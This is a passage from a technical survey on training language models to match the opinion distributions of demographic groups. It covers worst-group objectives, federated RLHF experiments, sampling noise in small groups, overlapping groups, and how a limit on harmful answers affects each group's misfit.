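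On the neighbour question, every shared output from 5% to 60% is Pareto optimal, because any move within that range hurts either A or C. Pareto optimality therefore rules out avoidable misfit but doesn't determine how to divide the rest among the groups. *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) proves that a model is min-max optimal if all its group losses are equal and no other model lowers every one of them. No shared output gives A, B and C equal losses, because any output equally far from A and C is closer to B.

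In *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) minimise the largest group error. Among the models that achieve that minimum, they then minimise the second-largest group error, and so on. The groups may overlap.

This definition is very sensitive to small errors, as one of their examples shows. Model 1 has errors of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three groups. Model 2 has errors of 0.5 plus a tiny amount, 0 and 0.5. The exact rule selects model 1 because its largest error is slightly smaller. If the best possible maximum is estimated slightly too high, an even random mixture of the two models, with errors of about 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, also becomes eligible and is selected instead. The second group's error then halves, while the third group's rises from 0 to 0.25. Survey shares contain sampling noise and training is inexact, so a practical version of the definition needs some slack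 at every stage. Diana and colleagues define a version whose results generalize to new data, given enough examples from each group. To make it computable, they limit the sum of the k largest errors instead of the kth largest error, because limits on the sums are convex.

### Federated experiments on survey questions

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) compares average, minimum and adaptive rules on GlobalOpinionQA and OpinionQA. In its federated setting, each group keeps its data and sends only scores to a central server. One training step works as follows.

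1. The model reads a question and writes a probability for each answer option. The prompt asks about "a typical group" and names none, so the output is shared.
2. Each group scores this output from 0 to 1 by its closeness to the group's predicted answer shares. The score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence on GlobalOpinionQA, and one minus the rescaled Wasserstein distance on OpinionQA.
3. The server combines the scores into one reward, which also gives 15% of its weight to correct formatting.
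4. Proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusts the model to make outputs with high rewards more likely.

The adaptive rule, APPA, keeps a running average h_g of each group's scores. It gives group g a coefficient α_g proportional to exp((1 − h_g)/0.1), scaled so the coefficients add to one. The reward is ln( (1/N) Σ exp(α_g r_g) ), or the plain average once the groups' scores are nearly equal.

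This formula resembles that of Park and colleagues, but its coefficients are positive, which on its own would favour well-served groups. When there are many groups, the coefficients are small, so this effect is slight and the formula is close to an average weighted by α_g. A group whose running score is 0.12 below another's gets about 3.3 times the other's weight, and a group 0.02 below gets 1.2 times. APPA is therefore much closer to the average than to the minimum.

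All three models first learned to give the most common answer across groups, then went through reinforcement learning with one of the rules. Each cell in the table gives the average score over the groups, followed by the score of the worst-served group, on questions held back from training. Higher scores are better.

| | Untrained | After first stage | Minimum | Average | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
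| GlobalOpinionQA, Gemma-2-2B | 0.682 / 0.672 | 0.786 / 0.779 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.664 / 0.659 | 0.785 / 0.781 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.730 / 0.723 | 0.730 / 0.724 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| OpinionQA, Gemma-2-2B | 0.763 / 0.658 | 0.835 / 0.714 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
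| OpinionQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.681 / 0.561 | 0.722 / 0.601 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.872 / 0.841 |

APPA has the highest average and the highest worst-group score in all five rows. The exception is the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, on OpinionQA, where minimum aggregation averaged 0.823 and APPA 0.780. Srewa and colleagues suggest that a model this small responds too weakly to the reward for the adaptive weights to help.

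In another task, the models ranked the options from most to least popular. The Borda score gives credit for each option in the right position, with more credit for positions near the top.

| | Minimum | Average | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, Gemma-2-2B | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
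| GlobalOpinionQA, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| OpinionQA, Gemma-2-2B | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| OpinionQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| OpinionQA, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

The paper's headline figure, a worst-group improvement of up to 28% over average aggregation, matches the first row here (0.461 against 0.359). On worst-group score, minimum aggregation beats average aggregation in all six ranking tests and APPA in two of them.

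### Why the minimum rule fell short

If training had fully succeeded, no rule could beat average aggregation on the average score or minimum aggregation on the worst-group score, at least on the training questions. APPA did both in all five rows of the first table. Differences in how well the rules train or generalise probably explain this, so the scores are not evidence that the worst-group objective is the wrong goal. The Qwen3-0.6B results on GlobalOpinionQA also suggest that training is the cause. Average aggregation left that model slightly worse than before training, while the other two rules improved it a good deal.

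The minimum group score is plausibly harder to train on. Each reward uses only the lowest group's score and discards the information in the others, and the lowest group can change from one question to the next. Sagawa and colleagues had similar trouble with an algorithm that reselected the worst groups at every step.

The minimum rule may also optimise something slightly different from the worst-group score in the tables. It appears to take the lowest group score on each question, while the score in the tables is the lowest of the groups' averages over all questions. Suppose two groups score 0.9 and 0.5 on one question, and 0.5 and 0.9 on another. Both average 0.7, but the minimum rule gives a reward of 0.5 on each question. Outputs that score 0.6 for both groups on both questions would earn a higher reward, although each group's average would fall to 0.6.

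The two objectives may also have had similar optima, because average aggregation weights every group equally, regardless of size. For A, B and C, equal weights under forward KL give 26.7% "yes", close to the worst-group optimum of 29.7%.

Srewa and colleagues also report a fairness index, which is 1 when all groups have the same score, even if that score is low. The index is hard to reconcile with the other results. For Gemma-2-2B on GlobalOpinionQA, minimum and average aggregation have almost the same average and worst-group scores, yet their indices are 0.9995 and 0.9695, respectively. These values imply that group scores on a typical question vary by about 2% of their mean under minimum aggregation and 18% under average aggregation.

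### The earlier study

The same researchers had found much smaller differences in December 2025. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) trained one Gemma model with two billion parameters on GlobalOpinionQA with six different rewards, and added a maximum rule. With Wasserstein distance as the reward, the adaptive, minimum and average rules all gave an average distance of 0.05 and a worst-group distance of 0.06. The maximum rule gave an average distance of 0.03 and a worst-group distance of 0.07.

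The adaptive and average rules probably matched because they were the same rule in practice. The earlier version switched to the plain average once the fairness index reached 0.9, and the model's index, measured by Wasserstein distance, was already 0.98 before reinforcement learning began. *APPA* raised the threshold to 0.99.

With forward KL as the reward, the maximum rule had the lowest Wasserstein distances, 0.04 on average and 0.05 for the worst group, compared with 0.06 and 0.07 for both the minimum and adaptive rules. This result is difficult to interpret because the printed formulas define the KL reward as a distance, so the largest value would come from the worst-served group unless the code reverses the sign.

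In the ranking task with Borda rewards, the adaptive rule had the best average score, 0.61, but plain averaging had the best worst-group score, 0.47 against the adaptive rule's 0.45. The paper's discussion gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's worst-group score, which contradicts the paper's table.

### What the scores measure

In both studies, the target shares are predictions from PluralLLM, a small network that extends the method of Zhao and colleagues and predicts a group's answers from a few examples. The researchers used it because many countries answered only some of the questions, and they used its predictions both to train the models and to score them. Cao and colleagues found that language models trained on country data make groups too similar. If PluralLLM does the same, the real conflict between groups is larger than it appears in these experiments.

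The groups shared one output, so no rule could have brought every score to 1 where their targets differed. Researchers could use the target shares to calculate the highest worst-group score that any shared output can reach on the same questions. Comparing the trained models with that maximum would show how much of the remaining misfit comes from training and how much from disagreement between the groups.

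## Which groups to use, and how small they can be

The calculations so far have treated the group distributions as known. A survey only estimates them, and the estimates are least accurate for the smallest groups. The list of groups matters too, because a worst-group objective protects only the groups on it.

### Misfit from chance alone

Suppose a model gives exactly the true distribution p for a group, and a survey of n people from that group finds the shares p̂. The measured forward KL is zero only if the sample happens to match p exactly. When the two are close,

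KL(p̂‖p) ≈ ½ Σ (p̂(a) − p(a))² / p(a).

Under random sampling, (p̂(a) − p(a))² averages p(a)(1 − p(a))/n. Substituting this gives ½ Σ (1 − p(a))/n, and over k answers the terms 1 − p(a) add up to k − 1. The expected misfit is therefore about

(k − 1) / 2n,

whatever the group's opinions are. The approximation is rough when only one or two people would be expected to choose some answer. Survey weights add noise, so n should then be the effective sample size, (Σ v_i)² / Σ v_i², where v_i is respondent i's weight.

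| People surveyed in the group | Expected misfit from chance, five answers | Misfit that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.040 nats | 0.095 nats |
| 200 | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

If a model matches 22 separate groups perfectly, with 50 respondents in each and five possible answers, sampling noise still makes the measured misfit average 0.04 nats per group, and the largest of the 22 averages about 0.11. Subtracting the expected 0.04 from each group leaves a largest misfit of about 0.07, when the true value is zero. The maximum is biased upward because it comes from whichever group's sample happened to differ most from that group's true opinions.

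*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that the same bias affects other common summaries of how unevenly a model serves groups, such as the gap between the best- and worst-served groups and the variance across groups. In an example using census data on income, the usual measures indicated significant differences between groups, but the differences were no longer significant after correction for sampling noise.

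Averaging over many questions brings each group's measured misfit close to its expected value, but small groups still look worse than large ones, as Hindus did in the results of Suh and colleagues. If the model matches a group of 50 perfectly and has a true misfit of 0.02 for a group of 2,000, the measured values will be about 0.04 and 0.021. If these stayed constant, the algorithm of Ramesh and colleagues, with η_λ = 0.1, would give the small group almost seven times the large group's weight after 1,000 steps. Training would then fit sampling noise in the small group and neglect the large group, which the model actually fits worse.

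### Pooling, shrinkage and thresholds

One remedy is to shrink a small group's shares towards a more stable estimate. The simplest version adds m imaginary respondents who answer like the whole population:

(n p̂_g + m p̄) / (n + m).

If the survey has 50 people from group C, m = 10 changes their 60% "yes" to 52.4%, and m = 50 changes it to 37.3%. Heavy shrinkage recreates the problem that per-group targets were meant to solve. It is safer to shrink towards a prediction based on the group's attributes, from a model fitted to all the groups together. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) pools data in this way to measure a system's performance, and its estimates are considerably more accurate than estimates made separately for each group, especially for small groups.

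Shrinkage also helps identify the worst group. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) simulated clinical trials of a drug that fails in one subgroup. Separate estimates identified that subgroup in 51% of the simulations, and one shrinkage method did so in 65%. The separate estimates were unbiased for the subgroup where the drug failed, but their 95% intervals for whichever subgroup looked worst contained the true value only 81% of the time.

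A designer can also ignore misfit that chance could explain by raising a group's weight only when its misfit exceeds a threshold like those in the table. Testing 22 groups at once raises the threshold for a group of 50 from 0.095 to about 0.17 nats. These thresholds become unreliable for very small groups, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) instead computes intervals by drawing many sets of shares that are plausible given the data.

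Thresholds make it harder for small groups to get extra weight, which is a drawback in a method intended to protect minorities. Large misfits still exceed the threshold, though. On a yes/no question, the threshold for 50 people is 0.038 nats, far below C's misfit of 0.55 at the population marginal. Dropping small groups altogether is cruder, and Lum and colleagues warn that it may further marginalise people who are already marginalised.

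### Collecting data where it is thin

More respondents reduce the noise directly. With five answer options, one more respondent lowers the expected misfit by about 0.0008 nats in a group of 50, 1,600 times the reduction in a group of 2,000. Interviewing equal numbers from each group, whatever its share of the population, therefore minimises the largest noise in any group.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study a related problem in preference training. A developer can afford human labels for some comparisons between replies, and a language model guesses the rest from a profile of each person. Their method chooses the labels one at a time. The value of a label is roughly

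(s/M) · w · (U + ε)^(ρ − 1),

where s is the error the label is expected to remove, M is the number of comparisons per person, w is the priority given to that person, and U measures how accurately the labels already represent them. The constant ε is small and positive. When ρ is below one, people with low U count for more. Other language models supply the estimates of s and U.

When humans labeled 20% of comparisons, the method represented people better than random selection did. In a collection of simulated African users, the average score of the worst-represented tenth was 77.1 out of 100 with no human labels, 81.8 with random selection and 87.5 with the method.

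Most of this gain came from finding comparisons that the language model guessed badly. Lowering ρ from 1 to −5, which favours poorly represented people, added at most 0.3 points for the worst-represented tenth. Doubling the priority of a chosen tenth of users raised their score by 9 to 10 points, but it also used over a third of the labels and lowered the scores of the average user and the worst-represented tenth.

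Ding and colleagues then trained models on the mixed labels, with ρ = −5 and double priority for the chosen tenth. These models achieved 75–86% of the average improvement that a full set of true labels would have brought. That test used synthetic preferences. The researchers also tried the selection method on OpinionQA but did not train models on the result.

### When groups overlap

A model can match the opinions of Democrats, Southerners and widows separately without matching those of people who belong to all three groups. Suppose 40% of young men and 40% of older women say yes to a question, no young women or older men do, and the four groups are equal in size. A model that answers "yes" 20% of the time, whatever the person's age or sex, matches men, women, younger people and older people exactly, but it is off by 20 points for every combination of age and sex.

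Using every combination of attributes quickly leaves too little data for each one. OpinionQA has about five groups per attribute. If 10,000 respondents were spread evenly over those groups, crossing two attributes would leave 400 people in each combination, crossing three would leave 80, and crossing five about three. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, lets users set a minimum group size and limit how many attributes are crossed.

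*Multi-group learning* lets groups overlap and trains one predictor to do nearly as well on each group as that group's own best predictor. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, adapt this idea to preferences and call their method Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF). They consider one prompt with m possible replies. A *lottery* assigns a probability to each reply and must stay within a KL divergence τ of a reference lottery.

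1. The algorithm keeps a lottery and a weight for each group.
2. When a user arrives, it mixes the lotteries of all the groups to which the user belongs, giving more influence to those with higher weights.
3. It draws one reply from this mixture and another at random from the remaining replies, and the user picks one.
4. It shifts the lotteries of the user's groups towards the reply that won, and raises the weight of any lottery that appears to beat the mixture.

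The finished model averages the mixtures from all the rounds. It doesn't require training a separate model for each combination of the K groups, of which there could be 2^K.

### What GLHF guarantees

For every listed group, the guarantee limits how far any permitted fixed lottery can beat the finished model. The margin is the chance that a group member prefers the lottery's reply, minus the chance that they prefer the model's. After T users, with probability at least 1 − δ, the margin for every group k is at most of order

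√( (m − 1)(1 + τ + log(K/δ) + log log(eT)) / (T p_k) ),

where p_k is the group's share of users. The product T p_k is the expected number of users from the group, so a group a tenth as large needs about ten times as many users overall for the same guarantee. The number of groups enters only through its logarithm, so adding groups costs little unless they are small.

The constants in the bound are large. With four replies, six groups, about 3,000 users, τ = 0.5 and 95% confidence, the full bound is below one, the largest possible margin, only for groups that contain roughly three quarters of the users. It therefore describes how the error scales but is too loose to guarantee results for small groups in an experiment of this size.

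Brodkey and colleagues also bound *distortion*, the average satisfaction a group would get from its own best permitted lottery divided by what it gets from the model, so a value of one means the model does as well as that lottery. They assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, where β measures how reliably people choose the reply they like more. With enough data, the bound approaches (β/2)(e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1), which is 1.08 for β = 1 and 2.07 for β = 4.

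The first test of GLHF used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. One of the six overlapping groups included everyone, and the other five were defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. Training used one simulated choice per person. A second test used a language model's ratings of six answers to one question. The main comparison was with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which finds a single lottery for the whole population that no other permitted lottery beats on average.

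| Worst-group distortion (lower is better) | Coffee ratings | AI-generated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal probability for every reply | 1.12 | 1.74 |

On the coffee ratings, both methods that ignored groups did worse for the worst-served group than giving every coffee the same probability. They raised average satisfaction across the population but lowered it for several groups. In these tests people always chose the option they had rated higher, so β was infinite and the distortion bound provided no guarantee.

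Unlike a worst-group objective, GLHF also protects groups that are not the worst served. But it concerns welfare, not distribution matching. Suppose each member of group C gets a satisfaction of one when the model gives their own answer and zero otherwise. A model that matches C's 60/40 split gives an average satisfaction of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A model that always gives the majority answer, "yes", gives 0.6, so it scores higher on welfare.

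*Multicalibration*, which Brodkey and colleagues describe among the earlier work on overlapping groups, is closer to the goal of matching opinion. It requires that if the model gives "yes" a probability of 30% for some members of a group, about 30% of those members say yes. When this holds at every probability level, the model's average probability of "yes" for the group matches the share of the group that says yes, even if the groups overlap.

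### Whether demographic groups are the right unit

Training by demographic group makes sense only if the group labels help a model predict opinions. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) measured how much these labels affect the answers of Mistral-7B, an open model not trained on survey shares. The groups were 169 combinations of two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the model's answers towards the new group's real answers by about 0.004 in Wasserstein distance, under 2% of the total error of about 0.37. For the instruction-tuned version, the figure was 3.9%.

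The model's internal activations did contain some relevant information. For combinations of age and party, Robbani could use them to predict a group's answers with an error of 0.211, compared with 0.300 for the model's own answers. But a baseline that averaged the other groups' real answers to the same question had an error of only 0.133, so most of the model's error was in predicting how people in general answer a question. The baseline needs real answers to that question, which a simulated survey usually lacks. Suh and colleagues found that training can also make a model use the labels more.

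Even a perfect model of demographic groups would leave much disagreement unexplained. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, cite earlier work in which personal attributes usually explained less than 10% of the variance in how people label texts. This share varies by task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found a strong link between age and ratings of toxic comments, but only a weak demographic signal in a dataset about the safety of chatbot replies.

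An alternative is to group people by their values. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had a language model read some of a person's ratings and write a short description of the values behind them. They then chose a few descriptions from 100 candidates and assigned each person to the one that best predicted their ratings. On all three large datasets with demographic data, these groups predicted new ratings better than the best single demographic attribute, with no more groups than that attribute had. Two value groups predicted toxicity ratings better than country did, and four predicted OpinionQA responses better than ideology did.

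The comparison somewhat favours the clusters, because assigning a person to one requires some of that person's own ratings. OpinionQA is also the dataset where demographics did best. All of a person's attributes together predicted their answers better than their individual value profile did, mainly because of political affiliation. One of the two main OpinionQA clusters consisted almost entirely of conservatives, so the clusters largely reflected ideology.

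Sorensen and colleagues argue that it may be fairer to represent people by values they endorse than by traits they didn't choose. But grouping by values can define a group by its prejudice. One of their toxicity clusters had the description "High tolerance for offensive language". In the neighbour example, the extreme case is to divide people into those who object and those who don't. Everyone in one group then says yes and no one in the other does, so the worst-group shared output is 50%, compared with 29.7% for groups A, B and C.

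### Training without group labels

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) avoids choosing groups. The designer specifies only α, the smallest share of the population that a protected group may have. Training then minimises the highest average loss under any reweighting of the data whose χ² divergence from the original data is at most (1/α − 1)². The χ² divergence is the average of (v − 1)², where v is the factor by which the reweighting multiplies a person's weight. The permitted reweightings include those that put all the weight on a single group with a share of at least α, so the worst-case loss is an upper bound on each such group's loss.

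In practice, the method picks a threshold η and minimises the average of max(loss − η, 0)². It ignores people whose loss is below η and gives more weight to the others the higher their loss. Hashimoto and colleagues tested it on an autocomplete system trained on tweets in two dialects. In a simulation based on users' ratings, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 among users assigned tweets in African-American English, the minority dialect. Satisfaction fell slightly among those assigned the majority dialect.

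For opinions, the people with the highest losses are those who give unpopular answers. In the neighbour example, 14.5% of the population say yes (they object to the neighbour), and most of them are outside group C. Putting all the weight on these people requires a χ² divergence of 1/0.145 − 1, or 5.9, and α = 10% allows up to 81. So if the model says yes less than half the time, the worst reweighting contains only people who say yes, and the best output is again 50%. Even α = 29% gives this result. Subtracting the entropy floor can't help, because there is no group entropy without groups. Averaging each person's loss over many questions would make the method less extreme, but it would still favour people whose answers are unusual for whatever reason.

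Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the minorities their method protects may differ from the demographic groups known to suffer discrimination. They add that an adversary could create a set of high-loss examples that resembles a minority, which would matter for a system that learns from its users.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also uses no group labels, but it aims for proportional influence. It infers from pairwise choices what share of people favour each answer, then gives each answer roughly that probability. On the neighbour question, this would bring "yes" back to about 14.5%, the population marginal, and badly served groups would lose their extra protection.

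## What a limit on harmful answers costs each group

Suppose a designer wants a model to match each group's answers, but sets a harm limit that lets it object to a neighbour of another race at most 20% of the time. The model can still match groups A and B, where 5% and 15% object, but not group C, where 60% do. No amount of training will remove the remaining misfit. The size of that misfit and its effect on the other groups depend on what the limit applies to and how the designer measures misfit.

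No published study appears to combine a worst-group objective for opinions with a harm limit. Jo notes that few papers try to train a model towards a distribution of human values, and methods for limiting harm come mostly from work on assistants' replies. The formulas and examples below are therefore newly derived from standard results about divergences, and nobody has tested them on a language model.

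### Where the limit applies

Let H be the set of harmful answers to a question, and let q_g(H) be the total probability the model assigns to these answers when it serves group g.

A limit on *each group's output* requires q_g(H) ≤ t for every group, so the model stays within t whichever group the prompt names.

A limit on the population average requires Σ w_g q_g(H) ≤ t, where w_g is group g's share of the population. Under this limit, q_g(H) can exceed t for one group if it is far enough below t for the others.

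A limit on *harm to each targeted group* caps the average probability of harmful answers separately for each group the questions are about, such as immigrants or women, rather than for each group of respondents. Suppose a second question asks about an immigrant neighbour, and 5.5% of the population would object. Averaging this with the 14.5% who object to a neighbour of another race gives 10%. A 10% cap on that average would change nothing, but a 10% cap for each targeted group would require the model to object less often to the neighbour of another race.

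The right kind of limit depends partly on the kind of harm. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) separates *instance harm*, which a single output such as a slur causes by itself, from *distributional harm*, which appears only over many outputs. Calling a doctor "he" once is harmless, but a model that does so far more often than it says "she" may cause distributional harm. A limit on the output each group receives suits instance harm, because every user who receives a slur is exposed to it, however rarely other users are. Researchers usually measure distributional harm by comparing groups, which is closer to setting a limit for each targeted group.

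Setting t by consensus can leave it with no effect. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) considers users who agree on how harmful each outcome is but tolerate different total amounts of harm, and defines their consensus as the highest total any of them tolerates. If A, B and C each tolerated their own current rate of "yes", the consensus limit would be 60% and would restrict none of them.

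### The lowest possible misfit

Take a group in which a share h gives harmful answers, and a limit t below h on the model's output for that group.

In total variation, the lowest possible misfit is h − t, because the model has to move at least that much probability from harmful answers to harmless ones. It doesn't matter which harmless answers receive it.

For forward KL, let s be the total probability that the model gives to harmful answers. The divergence splits into three parts:

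KL(p‖q) = kl(h, s) + h · KL(within harmful answers) + (1 − h) · KL(within harmless answers),

where

kl(h, s) = h ln(h/s) + (1 − h) ln( (1 − h)/(1 − s) )

is the divergence that remains after merging all the answers into "harmful" and "harmless". The other two parts compare the proportions of answers within each category, and the model can make both zero by keeping the group's own proportions. As s falls further below h, kl(h, s) rises, so the best permitted value is s = t and the lowest possible misfit is kl(h, t). The general principle is the data processing inequality, which van Erven and Harremoës state for a whole family of divergences: merging answers can never increase the divergence.

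The best output therefore rescales each category. Suppose 45% of a group would strongly object to the neighbour, 15% would somewhat object, 10% would mind a little without objecting, and 30% would not mind at all. Under a combined limit of 20% on the two kinds of objection, the closest permitted output cuts their shares to a third, giving 15% and 5%, and doubles the other two shares to 20% and 60%.

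The term h ln(h/t) grows without bound as t approaches zero, so a limit of zero makes forward KL infinite for every group with any harmful answers. This includes group A, where only 5% of people object.

| Limit on "yes" | Group A, forward KL | Group B, forward KL | Group C, forward KL | Group C, total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 40 points |
| 10% | 0 | 0.012 | 0.75 | 50 |
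| 5% | 0 | 0.070 | 1.14 | 55 |
| 1% | 0.041 | 0.28 | 2.09 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 0.15 | 0.61 | 3.47 | 59.9 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite | infinite | 60 |

Tightening the limit from 1% to 0.1% adds 1.38 nats to C's forward KL but less than one percentage point to its total variation. A designer who plans a very strict limit should probably not use forward KL to compare the limit's effects on different groups. At a limit of zero, forward KL can't rank those effects.

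Reverse KL stays finite. Its minimum is kl(t, h), which equals −ln(1 − h) when the limit is zero. That is 0.05 nats for group A, 0.16 for B and 0.92 for C.

### A penalty instead of a limit

A designer can also discourage harmful answers with a penalty. Let c(a) be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and let b be the size of the penalty. With reverse KL, the model minimises

KL(q‖p_g) + b Σ q(a) c(a) = Σ q(a) ln( q(a) / ( p_g(a) e^(−b·c(a)) ) ).

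The objective equals KL(q‖q*) − ln Z, where q*(a) = p_g(a) e^(−b·c(a)) / Z and Z makes the probabilities add to one. Since Z doesn't depend on q, the best output is q*. The penalty multiplies the group's share for each answer by exp(−penalty × harm) and rescales the results. The same formula works for intermediate values of c(a), such as 0.5 for "somewhat object".

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, use a general form of this result. They fix the average values of certain features of a model's text, for example requiring that half of all outputs mention a female character, and look for the distribution closest to the original model in this direction of KL. The solution always reweights the original probabilities by an exponential factor or is a limit of such reweightings. If an output must never occur, the solution drops it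 and rescales the rest, which corresponds to an infinite penalty.

Reducing C's "yes" answers to 20% means cutting their odds from 1.5 to 0.25. The penalty divides the odds by e^b, so b must be ln 6, or about 1.8. Applying that penalty to all groups would also lower A from 5% to 0.9% and B from 15% to 2.9%, although both were already within the limit. Under forward KL, reducing C to 20% takes a penalty of 2.5, which would lower A to 1.4% and B to 4.4% if applied to them too. To reproduce a limit on each group's output, the designer needs a separate penalty for each group, set to zero for any group already within the limit.

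### A 20% limit on each group's output

When the prompt names the group, the best model under a 20% limit says "yes" 5% of the time for A, 15% for B and 20% for C. The limit moves the model's answers for C away from the group's own by 40 points in total variation, or 0.38 nats. Most people in C object to the neighbour, but the model says "no" for them 80% of the time. A researcher who used the model to simulate a survey would find C only 5 points above B, when the true gap is 45.

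The people who lose under this limit can be a majority. If 60% of A, 50% of B and 5% of C objected, A would lose 0.38 nats and B would lose 0.22 under the same limit. Together they make up 90% of the population.

The limit also weakens the worst-group objective for the other groups, as happens whenever the worst-served group can't improve. Because C is stuck at 0.38, the objective has the same value for any output between about 0.001% and 20% for A, and between about 0.5% and 20% for B.

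A model that answers "yes" 20% of the time for all three groups is therefore optimal under this objective. That is a higher rate of objection to the neighbour than the population's 14.5%, even though the designer added the limit to reduce harm. If the model matched A and B exactly, its population average would be 10.5%.

The group weights make the problem worse during training. Suppose Ramesh and colleagues' algorithm starts with equal weights and updates them with a step size of 0.1, and the model soon matches A and B. C's loss keeps accumulating at 0.38 per step, so after 100 steps of an average run, C holds about 96% of the weight. Its gradient then pushes the model towards more "yes" answers, which the limit forbids. A's weight has dropped from 33% to 2%, so if A's output drifts away from 5%, training corrects it only about a sixteenth as strongly as it did at the start.

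Under cross-entropy, entropy causes a similar drift, which forward KL prevents. Forward KL doesn't help here, because the remaining 0.38 nats come from the limit, not from disagreement within C.

### Restoring the training signal

One remedy is to minimise the largest excess divergence, meaning the amount by which a group's divergence exceeds the lowest value the limit permits for that group. For C, that minimum is 0.38. The model that matches A and B now scores zero, while the model that says "yes" 20% of the time for everyone scores 0.094, the divergence for A, so training again favours correcting the output for A. Brodkey and colleagues make a comparable choice in GLHF when they judge each group's result against its own best permitted lottery.

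Excess divergence doesn't show how much the limit itself increases a group's divergence. C's score is zero even though the model has reversed C's majority, and it would still be zero under a 1% limit that raised C's divergence to 2.09 nats. The measure also fails when the limit is zero and the divergence is forward KL, because it then subtracts infinity from infinity. A designer can instead use total variation or reverse KL, or remove the harmful answers from the targets and match only the proportions among the harmless ones. Removing the harmful answer to a yes/no question leaves nothing to match, since the model must say "no" to everyone.

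The lexicographic rule of Diana and colleagues instead lowers C's loss to 0.38 nats first, then matches B and A. Unlike excess divergence, it leaves C's full misfit visible, but if C ends training at 0.45 nats, a designer can't tell from the order of the losses that 0.38 is due to the limit and 0.07 to poor training. The rule also gives C absolute priority, so when groups compete for a model's limited capacity, a tiny improvement for C outweighs any worsening of A's fit.

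Researchers could address both problems by reporting two numbers for each group, the cost of the limit and the excess above that cost. For C, these are 0.38 and 0.07. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), which studies prompts chosen to raise the worst-served group's score, also shows the need for more than one number. On a multilingual toxicity task, the prompts improved results for Amharic, but the worst-group score hid this gain because a different group now scored lowest. The study recommends also reporting the gain for the group that was worst at the start.

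Calling the 0.38 nats "unavoidable" is also risky, because they are unavoidable only once someone has chosen the limit. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to report what a safety rule restricts, who set it, and whether it suppresses some populations more than others. The estimate is also uncertain for small groups. With 50 respondents from C, the measured 60% has a standard error of about 7 points. A share one standard error lower would give 0.27 nats, and one standard error higher would give 0.52.

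### One output for everyone under the limit

If the prompt doesn't name a group, the model must answer "yes" at the same rate for every group. Under forward KL, the worst-group optimum is 29.7% without a limit. With a 20% limit, the optimum is 20%, because the largest divergence falls steadily as the rate rises towards 29.7%.

| Forward KL | No limit, "yes" 29.7% | 20% limit, "yes" 20% |
|---|---|---|
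| Group A | 0.197 | 0.094 |
| Group B | 0.059 | 0.008 |
| Group C | 0.197 | 0.382 |
| Average weighted by size | 0.142 | 0.089 |

The limit nearly doubles group C's misfit, but it halves group A's and almost eliminates group B's. The average misfit also falls, because the limit moves the output closer to the population marginal. However, the model gives harmful answers as often as the limit allows, even though the designer may have meant the limit only as an upper bound.

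Minimising the average instead gives 14.5%, which a 20% limit doesn't affect. If the limit is 14.5% or lower, both objectives give a shared answer exactly at the limit, so the choice between average and worst-group training makes no difference to that answer on this question.

Using excess divergence does change the shared output. Subtracting 0.38 from C's divergence leaves it at zero at the 20% limit, where A's is 0.094. Minimizing the largest excess therefore moves the output to about 17.4% "yes", where both groups' excesses are 0.071 and C's raw divergence rises from 0.38 to 0.45. The limit already excludes outputs close to C's opinion, and the subtraction also reduces C's influence on the choice among the remaining outputs. Excess divergence is therefore easier to justify for group-conditioned outputs, where improving the fit for A need not make C's worse.

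### A 10% cap on the population average

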